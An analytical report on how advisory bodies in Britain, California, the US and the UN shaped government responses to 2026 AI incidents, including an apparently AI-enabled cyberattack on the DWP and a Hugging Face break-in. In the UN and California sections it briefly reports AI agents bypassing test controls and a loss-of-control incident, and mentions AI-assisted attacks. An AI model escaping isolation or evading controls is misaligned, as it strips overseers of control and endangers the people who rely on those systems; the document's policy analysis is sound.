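Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, on Saturday 28 November. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he pressed both men on what they were seeing in their own research, how concerned they were about the pace of progress and what governments should do. He planned to call Sam Altman of OpenAI within days.

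Amodei and Hassabis were the right executives to ask about their own research, since no outside adviser could answer as well. The question could also cover a model that AISI might not have seen. Asking them what governments should do is riskier. They have thought about it for years, but any rule Burnham adopts will affect their companies, and perhaps their smaller competitors more.

Rishi Sunak had met the same three men, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, at Downing Street in 2023. They told him that AI's abilities were accelerating, with large consequences for jobs and national security. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes that meeting as the origin of AISI. By 2026, Britain had changed its prime minister twice and its governing party once, but its leaders still turned to the three men to learn how fast AI was moving, without any of them needing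 a seat on a panel.

Advisers have also moved from government to AI companies. Matt Clifford, who sat on the Frontier AI Taskforce's advisory board in 2023 and later advised the prime minister on AI, took a job at Anthropic in 2026. He planned to keep chairing ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it on AI. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called the Anthropic job a lobbying role and said holding both posts was "a clear conflict of interest". In a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having him step out of discussions.

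Burnham also announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair. Downing Street named no other members. Cabinet committees consist of ministers and take decisions, so this one isn't an advisory body. Its effect on the quality of advice will depend on who writes its papers and who attends to answer questions about them.

### Britain: the attack on the benefits department

DWP pays pensions and benefits to millions of people. It detected the attack on the night of 26 November and took down a range of online services as a precaution. The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026) reported that payments continued as normal and that the department had found no evidence of stolen personal details. Some services were still offline on 1 December.

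Burnham told MPs that the speed and nature of the attack indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. This was an early judgement, and IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) cautioned against treating it as a finished forensic finding. ThreatRoundup's *UK Prime Minister Says the DWP Hack Was AI-Enabled* (2026) listed what the government had not explained, including how the attackers got in, whether AI helped human attackers or ran the attack itself, and which agency had made the assessment. The agency's identity matters because advice from people who had read the department's logs would deserve more weight than advice from people who had only heard the attack described.

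The incident responders at the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but they said that the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses and gaining no abilities that ordinary criminals lacked. AI had made the attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper. Burnham said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of that rise may reflect better reporting, because the agency had just published guidance on what such attacks look like.

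If the weaknesses are old, the remedy is largely to repair or replace old systems, and the government already knew this. Martin (2026), in *British government takes services offline following ‘cyber incident’*, recalled that earlier in 2026 the government had admitted that its approach to its own cyber security was flawed and that it couldn't meet a target of protecting every government organisation against known weaknesses by 2030. An engineer on an advisory panel could have repeated the point with examples, but ministers already had the advice and, as with Covid testing, lacked the capacity to act on it.

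After the attack, Burnham ordered an investigation into its cause and asked DWP for an expert-led review of the lessons for other departments. He also asked the Cabinet Secretary for a rapid review of every department's defences. The government plans to pass a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would make providers of essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill doesn't yet cover government services such as DWP's, and the government promised only an amendment committing it to review whether to cover them.

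### Was SAGE consulted?

SAGE was one possible source of advice. Patrick Vallance, who chaired it through the pandemic, now chairs the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, so the government had someone who knew how to convene it. When Downing Street set out its response, it mentioned conversations with AISI and company heads, but not with SAGE or any outside operator of computer systems. The government may still have consulted them, because governments rarely list everyone they consult in a press release.

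Ministers might also have had reasons not to want SAGE. Cyber attacks already have their own responders, who were at work within a day. AISI already employs people who study frontier AI full time, whereas SAGE would have had to find them. But neither the responders nor AISI has SAGE's range of disciplines. AISI's directors wrote as the heads of one institute, whose staff probably share much of their training and evidence. A second group might have agreed with them, or argued that self-improving AI and the attack on DWP were separate problems that needed separate advice.

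### California: four advisers and an order

Governor Newsom named his advisers on 23 September. Newsroom America's *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) gives their backgrounds:

- Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University who works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.
- Alondra Nelson is a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study and a former acting head of the White House science office.
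- Rob Reich is a professor at Stanford University and a former senior adviser to the US AI Safety Institute.
- Jason Goldman helped to lead product work at Google and Twitter early on, and later became the first person to hold the post of chief digital officer at the White House.

Three of the four are academics, as were most of the leaders of the report that Newsom commissioned in 2024. Nelson, Reich and Goldman have all held federal posts. Goldman is the closest to a deployment practitioner, because as a product leader he had to get software working for the public. But he did that work in the early years of the two companies, and nothing in his biography suggests that he now runs AI systems.

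Newsom had already signed the executive order they were to advise on. In it, he asked for recommendations on placing independent verifiers inside frontier AI companies, on an emergency shutoff or "kill switch" for frontier models, and on widening the state's definition of a critical safety incident to include a loss of control like the one at Hugging Face. The advisers could still influence the details, but Newsom had chosen the main ideas before he named the advisers. Their praise that day for the order's questions was to be expected, since they had just agreed to help answer them.

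Hadfield, Nelson and Reich seem well suited to the question of verifiers, which is an institutional one about who pays them, whom they answer to and what happens when they find a problem. Advising on the kill switch also requires knowledge from engineers at the company, who would know whether it could shut down every copy of a model, and from the people who run services on that model, who would know what else would stop. If the hospital's agent depends on it, a shutoff in California could interrupt test results in Leeds. Some organisations must have lost a model at short notice when two Anthropic models were suspended in June, and Newsom's advisers could ask them how they coped.

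The order also requires the state's Government Operations Agency to consult the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Emergency managers know how organisations behave when something they rely on fails, so they might supply some of the operational knowledge the four advisers appear to lack.

### The United Nations: a warning without powers

In September, the UN's scientific panel responded to the Hugging Face break-in by warning that safeguards were "unravelling". According to IBTimes UK's *UN-Backed AI Panel Warns Safeguards Are 'Unravelling' After Agents Bypassed Test Controls* (2026), the panel said the incident had exposed weaknesses in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and the training of increasingly autonomous systems.

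The panel's members are mostly academics, and none is clearly a deployment practitioner. Yet people who run and secure systems deal daily with most of the weaknesses the panel identified. Only the training of autonomous systems is mainly a research matter. The members probably relied on published accounts of the incident, which would have given them the responders' findings without having responders on the panel. This suggests that a panel may not need practitioners as members if somebody has investigated the incident and published the results.

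The panel could warn governments but couldn't make them do anything. The table compares it with the other three.

| | Who gave the advice | What they know best | What they advised or were asked about | Government action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Four officials on the Super Intelligence Force | Law, finance, business and government | Incident reporting and company responsibility, with full recommendations due around February 2027 | Voluntary accord with companies; instruction to Anthropic to help the organisations affected |
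| Britain | AISI's directors, with calls to two company heads | Testing frontier AI; running the companies that build it | AISI warned that AI could outpace human control | AI Cabinet Committee; reviews of cyber defences; plans for a G20 agreement |
| California | Three academics and a former product leader | Governance, public policy and digital products | Independent verifiers, a kill switch and wider incident definitions | Executive order, signed before Newsom named the advisers |
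| United Nations | A panel of 40, mostly academics | Research in many fields | Weaknesses in controls on autonomous agents | None of its own; governments decide |

### Did membership make the difference?

To a fair extent, each group stressed what its members know best, as you'd expect if membership shaped these responses. Clayton, a former prosecutor and financial regulator, talked about liability and reporting. AISI's testers wrote about capabilities that might advance faster than their tests. Nelson talked about auditing and transparency as lasting institutions. But with only four cases, such a pattern is easy to find in hindsight, and the UN panel's operational findings don't fit it well.

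The groups also agreed more than their backgrounds would suggest. Clayton wanted companies to report incidents promptly, Newsom's order would widen the definition of an incident, and Burnham wanted developers to be "quick to report". All three governments favoured some outside checks on AI companies. If lawyers, testers and governance scholars all supported similar measures, replacing one group with another might not have changed the list much. They may have reached the same ideas separately, or read the same papers and talked to the same companies.

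The two governments differed more over whether to compel companies, and their leaders' political preferences explain that better than who the advisers were. In September Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He then reached a voluntary accord with the companies and chose senior members of his own administration for the Force. Newsom criticised Trump's approach, ordered work on binding requirements and chose advisers who supported that work. Both leaders had their preferences before they chose advisers, so the policy may have shaped the choice of advisers rather than the reverse.

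Preference can't explain everything, though. The Force began considering mandatory reporting, which goes further than a voluntary accord, within two weeks of its creation. Clayton cited the visa incident, in which an AI company's agents appeared on a government website, as a reason. The administration disliked regulation but seems to have moved a little towards it after that incident.

Britain is a better test, because Burnham inherited AISI from two earlier prime ministers and didn't choose its staff to suit his views. His views also seem to have changed. He told MPs that he had needed persuading to appoint an AI minister to the Cabinet and was now "extremely relieved" that he had. In July his government set up a taskforce to spread the use of AI, and by November he was calling for urgent international guardrails. This is the best evidence among the four cases that advice changed a leader's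 mind. But AISI, the AI minister, company heads and the attack on DWP all influenced him at about the same time, and he may have exaggerated his earlier doubts to make his conversion more persuasive.

Even AISI's role reflects earlier political choices. Its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). A US president who wanted a similar letter would have far fewer government testers to ask for one.

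Legal powers best explain how far each government could go. The United States could interrupt the use of two models through export law. California can legislate for companies based there. Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with testing. Anthropic's reported refusal suggests how much AISI depends on companies' consent. Stuart Harvey, chief executive of Datactic, told IT Pro that Britain shouldn't need permission and should consider making transparency a condition of operating there. The UN panel can't impose such a condition. Different members wouldn't have given any of these groups new powers, though they might have asked for them.

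The nature of the threat also mattered, especially to when governments acted. All of them faced the same Hugging Face incident, which led to an executive order in California and a warning from the UN panel by late September. In Britain, Onwurah questioned the AI minister about it on 4 September and asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough. The prime minister's strongest response came almost three months later, four days after attackers hit one of his own departments. AISI employed the same kinds of people throughout, so its staffing can't explain the delay. New evidence could explain part of it, since the directors wrote that self-improvement had come closer in recent months.

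The four groups also had different jobs. A panel that assesses evidence will tend to produce warnings, and a task force of officials will tend to produce plans for coordination, whoever their members are. The record suggests that membership had a modest effect. It probably influenced which risks each group emphasised, while law and politics had more influence on what governments did about them.

### Where responders and operators were heard

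Incident responders were the clearest source of advice in Britain, mainly about the attack on DWP. DWP staff worked with specialists from the NCSC and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre to investigate and restore services. The NCSC's account of old weaknesses and cheaper attacks was already public before the attack, so ministers had access to it.

The staff who run DWP's systems probably made an important contribution, though no list of advisers includes them. The department took online services down but kept paying pensions and benefits, which required knowing which systems could go offline without stopping the payments. Burnham said the government had been "prepared for this scenario", so the staff had presumably worked this out beforehand. The engineer in the hospital example has the same kind of knowledge about the shared login and the blood results.

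In the United States, critical infrastructure providers are among the groups the Force is supposed to approach. If it does, they will be heard, but they will have less influence than members because the Force decides what to ask them. The FBI's seat on the Justice Department's task force gives investigators a more regular role, though that group deals more with prosecutions than prevention. In California, the most likely route is the Office of Emergency Services. None of the governments named Hugging Face as an adviser in the announcements described here, although it knows better than anyone what the July break-in looked like from inside the affected systems. Officials may have spoken to it privately.

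The British reviews offer the next opportunity. When Downing Street announced the DWP review, it didn't say which experts would lead it, and the obvious candidates are security consultants and academics. The people who decided on the night of 26 November what to switch off, and those who then served claimants without the online system, would be cheap to include because they already work for the department. But the review may criticise their work, so it would be better for them to be members or witnesses alongside outsiders than to lead it.
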